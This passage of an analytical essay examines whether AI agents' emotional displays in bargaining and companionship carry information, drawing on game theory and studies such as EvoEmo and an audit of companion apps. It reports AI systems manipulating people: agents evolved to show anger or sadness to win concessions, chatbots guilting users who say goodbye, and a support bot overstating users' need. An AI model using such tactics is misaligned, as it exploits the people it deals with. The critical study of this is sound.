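In the forklift sale, the dealer learned nothing from "really disappointed" once every agent wrote it. The same is true of any free display that wins a better response, if senders of every type want that response. Some types might still use a display more often than others do, but only if the choice of display doesn't change how receivers respond.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperators and cheats both gain from the other player's trust, so both have a reason to display warmth. Suppose the receiver likes mutual cooperation enough to value it at 8 points instead of 5. Cooperating is then worth 1 point more than defecting if the partner cooperates (8 rather than 7) and 1 point less if the partner cheats (2 rather than 3). The receiver should therefore cooperate only if the partner is more likely than not to be a cooperator.

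Now suppose that 40% of partners are cooperators, and that 80% of cooperators and 30% of cheats write something warm before the game. Among 100 partners, 32 cooperators and 18 cheats are warm, so a warm partner has a 64% chance of being a cooperator and the receiver should cooperate. If all the agents' deployers then add "be warm" to their prompts, the chance falls back to 40% and the receiver should defect. The cooperators also lose, because they can no longer earn trust.

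The same logic applies to anger in price bargaining. Suppose the dealer now knows that every buyer can pay €12,000, but not which buyers will walk out unless they get the forklift for €10,000. Holding at €11,500 still earns the dealer an extra €2,500 if the buyer stays, while conceding earns an extra €1,000 for certain. The dealer should concede if the chance of a walkout is above 60%.

Suppose 30% of human buyers would walk out, and 80% of these buyers get visibly angry, compared with 20% of the others. An angry buyer then has a 63% chance of walking out, so the dealer should concede. But every buyer would like to pay €1,500 less. If they all instruct their agents to sound furious, the chance of a walkout after an angry message is only 30%. Holding the price is then worth €1,750 on average, so the dealer should ignore the anger.

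People can sometimes make a free threat credible just by making it. In the *Credible Threats* (2025) experiment, people who could send threats punished others more often at their own expense, and the threats deterred exploitation. The explanation is that people who make a threat expect to receive more, so they become angrier if they get less. An AI agent with a fixed price limit lacks this mechanism unless its designers or its training provide it.

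The same result can emerge without anyone reasoning it out. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, simulated a population in which players could promise to cooperate before a one-shot dilemma. Some players always promised and cooperated, and some promised but cooperated only with others who promised. Some defected without promising, and the rest promised and then defected. When players met at random and strongly favoured copying successful strategies, the false promisers took over. If choosing how to respond to a promise slightly reduced a player's payoff, those who defected without promising took over, presumably because few players were left to deceive.

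*Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* finds a similar problem with regret. When observers always consider a player's expression when judging its reputation, most players come to hide their defections with cooperative expressions, and cooperation falls. The paper calls this setting unrealistic and notes that many researchers consider human expressions hard to fake. The setting is more realistic when a prompt controls an agent's expressions.

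### A market where writing became free

These arguments describe what happens once senders and receivers have adapted. Until then, some deployers may not have set a tone, and receivers may still respond to AI agents as they did to people. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured such an adjustment in a labour market, using about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, although the signal was effort shown in writing and not emotion.

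Applicants on the site name a price and write a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the applicant had tailored it to the job. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $25.67. Applicants who spent longer generally wrote better proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. On average, applicants spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, so even this small effort was enough to make proposals informative.

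In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. In data from March 2024 onward, proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. A better proposal no longer predicted that a job would be completed with a five-star rating. The time an applicant spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers could not see how long that was.

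Employers adjusted only partly. They now valued a proposal one standard deviation better as much as a price cut of $14.85, or 58% of its earlier value. If proposals carried no information, rational employers should have given them no weight. Employers may still have been learning, or proposals may have contained information that the ratings did not capture. The comparison is also less certain because the ratings cover only applicants who were hired.

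The proposals' scores varied more than before, whereas in the simplest version of the theory all proposals would become alike. Employers could still recognise a good proposal, but they could no longer learn much from it about the person who sent it.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the harm from losing the signal completely by simulating the earlier market without it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Typed emotional displays may have less value to lose, since typing "really disappointed" has never taken much effort. A synthetic face or voice is a closer parallel, because human facial and vocal expressions are harder to fake.

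### When free talk still informs

The argument for ignoring displays fails when the sender benefits from the receiver knowing the truth, as the job applicant does in Farrell and Rabin's example. For example, if two agents are planning deliveries for the same company, neither gains by faking frustration about a route that keeps failing.

Bargainers' interests agree only in part, but Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that non-binding talk can still matter between them. In their model, a buyer and a seller can each claim to be keen or not before they name their prices. A buyer who sounds keen will probably pay more but makes the seller more willing to continue. Buyers with a lot to gain from the deal accept this trade-off, while buyers with little to gain would rather risk losing the deal. A seller has more reason to believe a buying agent's enthusiasm than its disappointment,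 because enthusiasm weakens the agent's position on price.

Partly shared interests can also produce signals that are only sometimes honest. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, model an emotional-support chatbot that benefits when people use it. Its best policy is to tell users who need support that they do, and sometimes to tell other users the same. Suppose 30% of users need support, and users engage only if such a message is at least 50% likely to be true. The chatbot can then send it to 60% of users, half of whom don't need support. If users require 75%, it can send the message to only 40%, so more sceptical users get more honest messages. This kind of model assumes that the sender commits to a policy that receivers know, but a dealer usually doesn't know a purchasing agent's instructions.

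The outcome can also depend on who meets whom. Song and colleagues also placed 40,000 simulated players on a grid, where each played only with its four neighbours. Cooperators could form clusters, and those who checked for a promise protected those who cooperated with everyone. When exploiting a cooperator yielded 20% more than mutual cooperation, both kinds of cooperator survived if deliberation reduced a player's payoff by between about 14% and 26% of the reward for mutual cooperation.

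However, deliberation also reduced the false promisers' payoffs. When deliberation was free, cooperation survived only if exploitation yielded at most about 2% more. An AI agent's deliberation costs very little compared with the value of most deals, so the result is less encouraging for AI agents than for people.

In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) provide the best evidence that free messages from a machine can be useful. They built a learning program called S#, which switches between strategies and sends messages from a fixed list that includes plans, praise, threats and expressions of hatred. In their final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with one another and with S#, without being told who their partner was. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people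 and S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did, but participants' ratings suggested that it communicated about as effectively.

Players in these games would meet again, so they had a reason to agree on a plan and keep to it. They also had no hidden price limits to discover. The published version, *Cooperating with machines* (2018), covers only games with perfect information and leaves other kinds to future work. As in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with GPT-5.2, the messages could therefore help players coordinate without revealing anything one side wanted to hide.

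S# also derived its messages from the strategy it was following, and it usually carried out the plans it proposed. Many human participants broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# programs if they had kept their promises and not abandoned cooperation once it was established. If a deployer sets an agent's tone separately from its strategy, the other side has no such reason to rely on the agent's messages.

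## The view that AI displays exploit the people who read them

Relying on emotional displays helps people read one another, but they may keep doing so after the displays have stopped being reliable. The habit then puts them at a disadvantage, and a deployer can profit from it.

A display exploits a receiver when it moves the receiver's belief further than it warrants and the sender gains as a result. The warranted belief depends on how often each type of that particular sender shows the display. Even an informative display can exploit. Suppose dealers have learned from human buyers that a complaint about the price means a 75% chance that the buyer's limit is €10,000. A company then launches purchasing agents that complain after every quote if their limit is €10,000 and after 80% of quotes if it is €12,000. Their complaints are still slightly informative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, but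 they warrant only a 56% belief in the lower limit. A dealer who believes 75% will cut the price and earn an extra €1,000, when holding firm would have earned €1,111 on average. Every buyer with the higher limit who complains saves €1,500.

An ordinary misreading of an emotional display doesn't benefit the sender. If a dealer mistakes a tired buyer for a furious one and calls off the sale, the buyer loses too, and so has a reason to correct the mistake. A sender who gains from a misreading has a reason to repeat the display and to look for others that mislead people more.

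The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave this idea its classic form in *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* (1978). In one of their examples, a male cricket sings and a female walks to his burrow, so he doesn't have to drag her there. Dawkins and Krebs argued that natural selection favours signals for their effect on the receiver's behaviour, whether or not the signals carry accurate information. Their idea of manipulation is broader than exploitation as defined here, since the female cricket may well find a suitable mate. An anglerfish's lure is a clearer case of exploitation, because it looks like food to the small fish that approach it.

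A company that tries several prompts for its AI agent and keeps the one that earns the most may end up with an exploitative emotional display, even if no one decided to deceive.

### Anger and concessions

The psychologists Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead provided the best-known evidence that anger helps negotiators in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004). *Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes the experiments in detail. In the first, 128 students in Amsterdam each tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, bargaining by computer over the price, the warranty and the service contract. They earned points that counted towards a lottery, and the best possible deal was worth 760. The buyer was a program that made the same series of offers to everyone.

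After three of the rounds, the seller saw a note about what the buyer planned to offer next. For some sellers the first note began "this offer makes me really angry", for others "I am happy with this offer", and for the rest it gave only the planned offer. Over six rounds, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points for the angry buyer, 173 for the one who expressed no emotion and 122 for the happy one.

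Sellers who faced an angry buyer also became angrier, but they conceded more. Catching the buyer's mood would not alone explain this, because it should have made them more stubborn. A second experiment, with 103 students, suggests that sellers used the anger to estimate the buyer's limit. When the buyer made only small concessions, students thought an angry buyer had a tougher limit than a happy one (8.98 against 7.17 on a scale of 15 levels). They conceded 240 points to the angry buyer and 73 to the happy one. When the buyer made large concessions, its emotions had no clear effect, presumably because a good deal already seemed likely.

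The buyer's anger gave no information about its later offers, because the experimenters had fixed those in advance. But the students had good reason to believe the anger. The experimenters had told them that the buyer didn't know anyone would see the notes, so it looked like a private admission. An AI agent usually addresses its displays to the other side, so the reader has more reason to doubt them.

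The third experiment added messages that the buyer knowingly sent. Angry messages frightened the students and made them respond less to what they had learned about the buyer's private feelings. Deliberate anger may work partly through fear, without telling people much about the sender's limit. But Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) note that some studies find more cooperation after happiness than after anger. One reason may be that anger at an offer suggests a tough limit, while anger at the other person is an insult.

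Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch applied the same approach to virtual agents. In 2011 they found that people conceded more to an agent that showed anger than to one that showed happiness. In a 2012 follow-up, *The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals*, they asked 204 people online to imagine selling the same phones. Each person saw an opening offer worth 655 points to them, watched a video of an agent reacting to it, and said what they would offer next.

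| Emotion shown | Conceded to a supposed human buyer over six rounds (van Kleef) | Conceded to a virtual agent in one imagined counteroffer (de Melo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 210 | 138 |
| None | 173 | 97 |
| Happiness | 122 | 52 |

The order is the same in both studies, although with the virtual agent only the difference between anger and happiness was statistically clear. Participants also made a large concession, of 126 points, when the agent showed a face meant to express guilt. Earlier work had found that people concede less to a guilty opponent, but these participants rated the face as more sad than guilty, and people also tend to concede to sad opponents.

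A much simpler face can have a similar effect. In *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face* (Terada and Takeuchi, 2017), 26 students in Japan played the ultimatum game, in which a rejected split leaves both players with nothing. Each student used a slider to propose a split of 100 points, worth about $10, to a small robot with a screen for a head. For half of them, the corners of a mouth drawn on the screen rose as the offer increased and fell as it decreased. These students offered 51.6 points on average, compared with 38.7 from those who saw a mouth that did not move.

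Afterwards, 10 of the 13 students who saw the moving mouth said they had realised a program controlled it. In a second experiment, students who thought they were playing against a friend made almost the same offers, at 51.1 points with a moving mouth and 40.2 with a still one.

A selfish proposer who raises an offer from 38.7 to 51.6 gives up about 13 points to reduce the risk of rejection. Even if the larger offer were certain to be accepted, the proposer would gain on average only if the smaller one had more than a 21% chance of rejection. Terada and Takeuchi cite a review of 75 results in which proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. On those figures, the students probably gave up more points than the lower risk was worth. They may also have enjoyed being kind to the robot, or simply moved the slider until the mouth was straight, which happened at exactly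 50 points. An experiment with the straight mouth at a different offer could test the last explanation.

People in these studies responded to displays in ways that would earn the sender money, but nobody measured how much more they would infer from real agents' displays than those displays justify.

### Emotions selected for profit

Until recently, an experimenter or a designer had to decide which emotions an agent should show. Researchers have now built systems that search for the most profitable ones. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, did this for language models that haggle over second-hand goods. EvoEmo finds emotions for the buyer by a process modelled on natural selection:

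1. The program creates a set of random emotion policies. The core of each policy is a table giving the chance of moving from any of seven states (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral) to any other.
2. A buyer using one of these policies negotiates with a seller. Before each of the buyer's replies, the program draws the next emotion from the table and tells the model that it feels that emotion.
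3. The program scores the result. A failed negotiation scores zero, and a deal scores more if the price is lower and the buyer reaches it in fewer turns.
4. The program keeps the best policies. It creates new ones by splicing together the emotion sequences of high-scoring policies and changing some emotions at random.
5. The new set goes through the same process. In the main experiments, the program did this five times.

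The score for a deal is proportional to

savings / (1 + log(turns))

where savings is the share of the gap between the seller's asking price and the seller's cost that the buyer wins. If a seller asks $500 for a sofa that cost $300, and the buyer gets it for $400, savings is 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the score is 0.18 if the deal takes six turns and 0.14 if it takes twelve.

This score does not reward a buyer for showing emotions that match its price limit. The buyer's next emotion depends on its previous emotion and chance, not on the seller's latest offer, so it can display anger just after the seller has made a generous concession. Any information in the display would be a by-product of the search for lower prices.

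In one test, the search raised buyers' discounts from 11.4% of the asking price after one round of evolution to 35.4% after three and 41.7% after five. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100%, and their average length fell from 9.5 turns to 6. Long and colleagues also tried all nine pairings of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyer and seller, with 20 sales in each. In every pairing, evolved emotions saved the buyer more than a single fixed emotion or no emotional instructions.

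The sellers conceded to different emotions. GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek to sadness and fear. Gemini hardly responded to any fixed emotion but conceded more to the evolved sequences. Since EvoEmo's policies were tested on the same opponents used to develop them, they may exploit quirks of those particular models. The paper also reports that sellers learned to invent deadlines and make false claims about their goods. But EvoEmo changed only the buyers' emotions, so the sellers probably had these tactics already.

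Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, trained a small language model to choose which emotion to show in a negotiation and how to express it. They first recorded 8,000 negotiations with random emotions in each of four settings, including debt collection. One part of the system learned from the outcomes which of 28 emotions to show at each point. A second part learned how to express the chosen emotion in words, first by imitating the best quarter of the recorded replies and then from another model's ratings.

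In the debt negotiations, the trained model scored 72.2 out of 100, counting failed negotiations as zero, while the same model scored 8.8 without training. Much of this gain came from learning to bargain, since a simpler version that only imitated good replies, without emotion labels, scored 55.0. A version trained in the same way as the full system but without the labels scored 38.4, and a comparison with that version alone would attribute about half of the gain to emotion. Each setting had only 20 test cases, and in disaster rescue the full system did worse than the untrained model (30.0 against 37.9).

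EmoDistill's debt training carried over to some unfamiliar opponents. The model scored 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, but only 13.3 against a much smaller model. The two higher scores make it less likely that its success depended entirely on the quirks of one opponent.

The third system, described in *EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026), adapts during the conversation. Three advisers each recommend the agent's next emotion. One uses a table of payoffs for pairs of emotions, one learns from rewards, and one uses a language model to judge which emotion would be psychologically plausible. The system gives more weight to advisers whose recommendations have worked. Its gains were often small. In debt collection with GPT-4o-mini, it reached a deal every time, compared with 90% for an agent without emotional guidance, but the average outcome was almost the same (14.8% against 14.5%).

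Long and colleagues also had GPT-5 look for deceptive or coercive tactics in disaster-rescue negotiations against an opponent that applied pressure. With GPT-4o-mini as the negotiator, the manipulation rate was 61.5% when the agent followed only the payoff table, 42.4% when it followed only the adviser on plausibility, and 51.4% when it combined all three. The result fits the worry that an agent becomes more manipulative when it chooses emotions purely for their payoff, but it rests on one model's judgement of simulated conversations.

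All three systems negotiated only with other AI models, so their results do not show that optimised emotions would work on people. EmoDistill's ethics statement says nobody should use it to manipulate human users. But the uses that motivate EmoMAS include some in which the other party would be a person, such as bargaining with debtors, calming trapped disaster victims and persuading children to go to bed.

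Keskin and colleagues come closer to a human test, although in their study the robot read people's emotions rather than the reverse. Sixty-six people negotiated twice with a humanoid robot that watched their faces and adjusted its demands. In one session, the robot's software for reading expressions kept adapting to the individual, and in the other it stayed fixed. The adaptive robot won better deals for itself and drew larger concessions, although the participants' own results were not significantly worse. Someone could combine such a robot with emotional displays selected for profit, and it would then learn from each person's face which displays were working.

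### Companions that object to a goodbye

AI companion apps offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Most of the companies behind these apps earn more, through adverts, subscriptions or purchases, if a user who wants to leave stays. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how the chatbots respond when users say goodbye.

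The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges of small talk, it said goodbye. They collected 200 of the chatbot's replies to this goodbye from each app, and two of them classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, and the share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

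This contrast suggests that companies can avoid such replies, but it does not show that the other five companies intended them. The chatbots may have learned these replies from fiction in their training text or from characters that users had written.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five replies based on the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

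| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Objects that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

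Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did, but the most effective one contained almost no emotion, and the neediest reply was the least effective. Questionnaire answers suggested that people kept talking after "one more thing" out of curiosity and answered the other replies out of anger. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra messages. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued, participants repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

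This fits the definition of exploitation better in some cases than in others. Someone who stays to hear "one more thing" seems to believe that the chatbot has something worth hearing. If it doesn't, the belief has moved too far and the company gains. But someone who stays to tell the chatbot off need not have formed any false belief about it. That is closer to Dawkins and Krebs's manipulation, in which the signal only has to influence the receiver's behaviour.

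The effects were also short. Even "one more thing" kept people less than a minute and a half longer than the neutral farewell did, and the participants were paid and had no existing relationship with the companion. In another experiment with 1,160 people, this reply worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to depend on much attachment. Appeals to guilt might have a stronger effect in a relationship that has lasted for months, but these experiments did not test that.

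### Whether exploitation defeats itself

The main reply to this view is that exploitation cannot last, because people who lose by trusting a display will learn to ignore it, and people who feel used will deal with someone else. Krebs and Dawkins themselves argued in 1984 that manipulation leads receivers to evolve resistance, which in turn favours more persuasive signals.

Learning protects people less than this suggests if they cannot tell exploitative senders from honest ones. In the forklift example, human buyers might complain after 60% of quotes if their limit is low and 20% if it is high, while AI agents complain every time. If 30% of buyers use agents and the dealer can't tell which, a buyer who complains still has a 62% chance of having the low limit. The dealer should cut the price whenever that chance is above 60%, so ignoring complaints becomes the better policy only when agents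 make up more than 37.5% of buyers. Below that share, human complaints are informative enough that even a dealer who knows all these figures will keep giving €1,500 to agents that could have paid the full quote.

Retaliation is a more immediate threat to the sender. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, compared surface acting, in which negotiators show anger they do not feel, with deep acting, in which they first make themselves feel it. People made higher demands of negotiators who used surface acting than of those who showed no emotion, because they trusted the surface actors less. They made lower demands of negotiators who used deep acting than of those who showed no emotion, because the deep actors seemed tough.

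Campagna, Mislin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Consequences of Emotional Misrepresentation in Negotiation*, studied how faking anger affects negotiators during and after a deal. They noted that much of the evidence that anger helps negotiators came from computer programs or actors posing as negotiators. When they had real negotiators fake anger in four studies, it brought little advantage in the deal itself. They also found an effect they call blowback: the faked anger made the other side truly angry and lowered trust on both sides, which hurt the negotiators later, when the two sides had to carry out the agreement or deal with each other again.

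An AI agent may escape some of the punishment for faking anger, because typed text has no face or voice to reveal that the anger is faked. Readers might still assume that all anger from a machine is faked and punish it. In that case, the agent would do worse than if it had stayed calm.

The remaining drawback depends on whether the two sides deal with each other again, because people resent angry opponents. In van Kleef's first experiment, sellers rated their impression of the angry buyer at 1.68 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the happy one, even though they had conceded more to the angry buyer. Participants in the 2012 study by de Melo and colleagues were also less willing to negotiate again with the angry agent than with the joyful one (4.32 against 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 7).

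Suppose an angry message saves a company €1,500 on a forklift but makes the dealer 20 percentage points more likely to refuse its business in future. The company still gains unless that future business is worth more than €7,500 to it. If the agent meets each dealer only once and the sale ends at the handover, the dealer's resentment costs the company nothing. But the company could still lose out if the dealer has to deliver or service the forklift, because an angry dealer can do the job badly.

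Customers who each meet an agent only once can also warn one another. After the first companion experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's goodbye on Reddit. Other participants joined in, calling their chatbots clingy or possessive. If they had been customers of a real app, its company might have lost potential users.

But people can warn others only about tactics they object to. In the companion study, the needy and coercive replies made people much more likely to say they would quit. The "one more thing" reply did not, although readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. That reply kept people longest and was also one of the safest for the company, so a company that dropped every tactic its customers complained about would still use it.

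EvoEmo would not learn to avoid tactics that people resent, because its score counts nothing that happens after the deal. A deployer could add a penalty for each customer who never returns. The system would then favour displays that win concessions without causing resentment, but those displays could still mislead people.

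## The view that cost, reputation or verification can make displays credible

An emotional display that senders lose nothing by making stops being good evidence once cheats gain by copying it. People who build agents or run markets can try to prevent this by imposing a loss that falls mainly on cheats. They can require senders to give something up to make a display, let a false display damage the sender's reputation, or have someone check the display against the agent's real objective.

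### Paying before a long relationship

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains more from trust than a cooperator does, so charging both the same amount cannot separate them, but it can in a longer game. Suppose two players meet for ten rounds with the usual payoffs. If neither trusts the other, both defect throughout and earn 30 points each. A cooperator whose partner trusts it earns 5 points a round, or 50 in total. A trusted cheat earns 7 in the first round, but its partner then defects too, so it earns 3 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 34.

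Trust is therefore worth 20 points to the cooperator and 4 to the cheat, so only the cooperator gains by making an opening payment of between 4 and 20 points to earn it. If the payment is 12 points, a cooperator that pays ends with 38 and a cheat that pays ends with 22, compared with the 30 that either would have earned without trust. The partner can believe a friendly greeting that comes with such a payment, even though the greeting alone would be worthless as evidence.

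The payment deters only impatient cheats. A cheat that waits until the fifth round to defect gains 12 points from being trusted, and one that waits until the last round gains 22, more than a cooperator gains. Any payment large enough to deter the most patient cheat would also deter cooperators. But that cheat's partner still earns 47 points, from nine rounds of cooperation and one betrayal. The payment shows that the sender plans to cooperate for some time, which may be all the partner needs to know.

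The partner may not need the payment. Trusting an impatient cheat leaves the partner with 29 points instead of 30, while trusting a cooperator earns it 50, so it should take the risk if more than 1 in 21 senders are cooperators. An opening payment matters most when cheats greatly outnumber cooperators, which could happen if anyone can launch thousands of agents at almost no cost.

### Guilt as a loss of points

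Displaying guilt after a harm can be useful because a single lapse may otherwise end a good relationship. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* gives the example of two hunters who regularly share meat. One fails to share because he is especially hungry, the other withholds meat in return, and both go on refusing. An apology could stop this, provided that the wronged hunter can tell a one-time lapse from an intention to keep withholding meat.

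*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models guilt as a loss of points after defecting. The *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* published the work in 2025 as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*. Pairs of simulated players play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 point each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 2.

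Two of the six strategies, always cooperating and always defecting, involve no guilt. The other four defect in the first round and can then feel guilty, which costs them points each time. They differ in whether guilt makes them start cooperating, and in whether they feel it after any defection or only if the partner feels guilty too. Cimpeanu and colleagues call guilt that depends on the partner "social". It has an extra cost because the player must show its own guilt and read the partner's.

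Suppose that a player loses 1.5 points when it acts on guilt and none for reading its partner's emotions. Against a constant defector, a player whose guilt makes it cooperate regardless of what its partner feels loses 1.5 points once and then 1 point in each of nine rounds. It ends at −10.5, while the defector earns 18. A player with social guilt sees that the defector feels none, so it keeps defecting and both end with zero. When two players with social guilt meet, each loses 1.5 points after the first round and then cooperates nine times, ending with 7.5.

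The cost of guilt also has to be high enough. One of the six strategies loses points to guilt after every defection but never reforms. A partner with social guilt sees the guilt and starts cooperating. From then on, the unreformed player can earn 2 points minus the cost of guilt each round by defecting, or 1 point by cooperating. If guilt costs 0.5 points, the unreformed player earns 13 points over the game, compared with the 8.5 that two reforming players each earn. If guilt costs 1.5 points, it earns only 3. So when reading the partner is free, guilt deters this strategy only if it takes away more than the 1 point gained by defecting.

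Very costly guilt fails for a different reason, at least in a population where any two players may meet. Players who always cooperate do better than those who feel guilty, and constant defectors then exploit these cooperators. Cooperation in this setting was highest when guilt cost about as much as cooperating, and only if reading the partner cost little. Players who felt guilt regardless of the partner did not survive, because defectors exploited them.

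The results changed when players met only their neighbours. On a grid where each player had four neighbours, social guilt dominated when guilt cost about 1 to 8 points and reading the partner cost at most 0.1. The researchers also tried networks in which a few players had very many connections. When cooperating gave the partner 4 points instead of 2, these networks produced more cooperation than the grid, and even guilt that ignored the partner became common. Guilty players formed clusters, so they met players who always defected less often. A purchasing agent that can contact any seller is closer to the first population, where guilt was least likely to succeed.

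Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that designers could build guilt into artificial agents to make them more cooperative. But in their model, any player that shows guilt loses some of its payoff, whereas a company can have a language model write "I feel terrible about that" without anyone losing anything.

### Apologies with money and without

Compensation is easier to believe than expressed guilt because the injured party receives it. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* explains why compensation can show sincerity. An exploiter might apologize only to be forgiven and exploit the victim again, but compensating the victim can cancel the gain from doing so. An offender who wants the relationship to last can make up the loss through later cooperation.

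Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, simulated players who could agree in advance to cooperate in every round but sometimes defected by mistake. In the basic version, a player who defected paid its partner a fixed penalty and the agreement ended. The most successful players then usually took revenge by defecting for the rest of the game. In a second version, the defector could apologise by paying a different sum, and the agreement continued.

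Apologies worked best when they cost more than cooperating but less than the penalty for breaking the agreement. When they cost less than cooperating, fake apologisers took over, joining agreements, defecting on purpose and apologising every time. With the payoffs of the ten-round example, a cheat that exploits a cooperator and gives up 1 point for each apology keeps 6, so it will defect and apologise in every round. An apology of 3 points leaves the offender with 4 and raises the victim from 2 points to 5, the same as cooperation would have given. In the simulations, large enough apologies raised cooperation substantially even when players made mistakes in about 10% of their moves.

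The largest test of costly apologies on real customers, reported by Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, involved 1.5 million riders of the ride-hailing company Uber. Their trips were among the most delayed 5% in their city, generally 10 to 15 minutes or more behind the app's estimate. The researchers assigned the riders to eight groups. An hour after the trip, three groups received an emailed apology, with wording such as "we hate that your latest trip fell short". Three received an apology and a $5 coupon, one received the coupon without an apology, and one received nothing.

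| Email after the late trip | Average spending in the next week, after discounts |
|---|---|
| None | $45.42 |
| Apology only | $45.75 |
| Coupon only | $45.74 |
| Apology and coupon | $45.65 |

The groups differed slightly from the start, which makes the apology look as good as the coupon in these averages. After adjusting for this, Halperin and colleagues found that the coupon alone raised spending by about 1.5% over the week, while none of the three apologies had a clear effect on its own. Over 84 days, riders who had received only an apology spent slightly less than those who had received nothing. An apology that promised more reliable arrival times reduced riders' trips by about 1%.

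Repeated apologies could also backfire. Among riders who had three late trips, those who received a third apology with a coupon spent less afterwards than those who received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think customers hear an apology as a promise to do better, and so judge the next failure more harshly.

The experiment supports the claim that words alone achieve little, but it is less clear that the coupon worked as a signal. It did about as well without an apology, so riders may simply have liked the money. However, coupons that Uber sent at random times did worse than those sent after a late trip, which suggests that riders took the timing into account. But riders could use the random coupons several times within a week, and each use lowered their spending after discounts, which may also explain the difference. Only about 30% of recipients opened the emails.

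Halperin and colleagues cite an experiment on an auction site in which an apology alone improved customers' ratings of a seller more than an offer of money did. Changing a rating takes customers almost no effort, and the money may have looked like a bribe.

*Predictable and predictive emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) also found, in a laboratory study, that free apologies were associated with renewed trust. In each of 229 pairs, a trustee made a non-binding promise to return a certain amount of money. The investor could keep $5 or give it up, in which case the trustee received $20 and decided how much to send back. Afterwards both players rated their emotions, and then they learned that they would play once more. Before this second game, the trustee could send the investor a free message.

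Investors trusted 191 trustees in the first game, and 36 of them returned less than they had promised. Each extra point of guilt on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a trustee apologised by about 3.6, after adjusting for how far the trustee had fallen short of the promise. The odds of renewed trust were about 14 times higher after an apology, although the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 140. Trustees chose whether to apologise, so something else about them may explain part of the difference.

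The investor most needed to know whether an apologetic trustee would now keep its word. Among the 36 trustees who had broken their promises, guiltier ones came somewhat closer to keeping their second promise, but the tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance. Schniter and Sheremeta nevertheless argue that free messages can be reliable because emotions influence who sends them and what they contain.

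A deployer can break this link by instructing its agent to apologise after every failure. The length of the message would then mean little too, although trustees who had broken their promise and exploited the investor wrote 19 words on average, compared with 6 for those who had treated the investor well.

Real payments would restore a cost. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes the cost of an apology as one that the offender bears personally, but when an AI agent compensates a customer, the deployer pays. The payment may show that the deployer wants to keep the customer, but if the deployer cannot predict how the agent will behave, the payment does not show this to the customer either.

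Deployers can also treat such payments as a business expense. In the ten-round case, a cheat that gains 4 points from trust still loses by paying 12, however large its budget. But if every payoff is ten times larger in one relationship, the separating payment there lies between 40 and 200 points. A deployer that always pays 12 could behave honestly in small deals and cheat in the large one, so the payment has to grow with the stakes.

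### A reputation to lose

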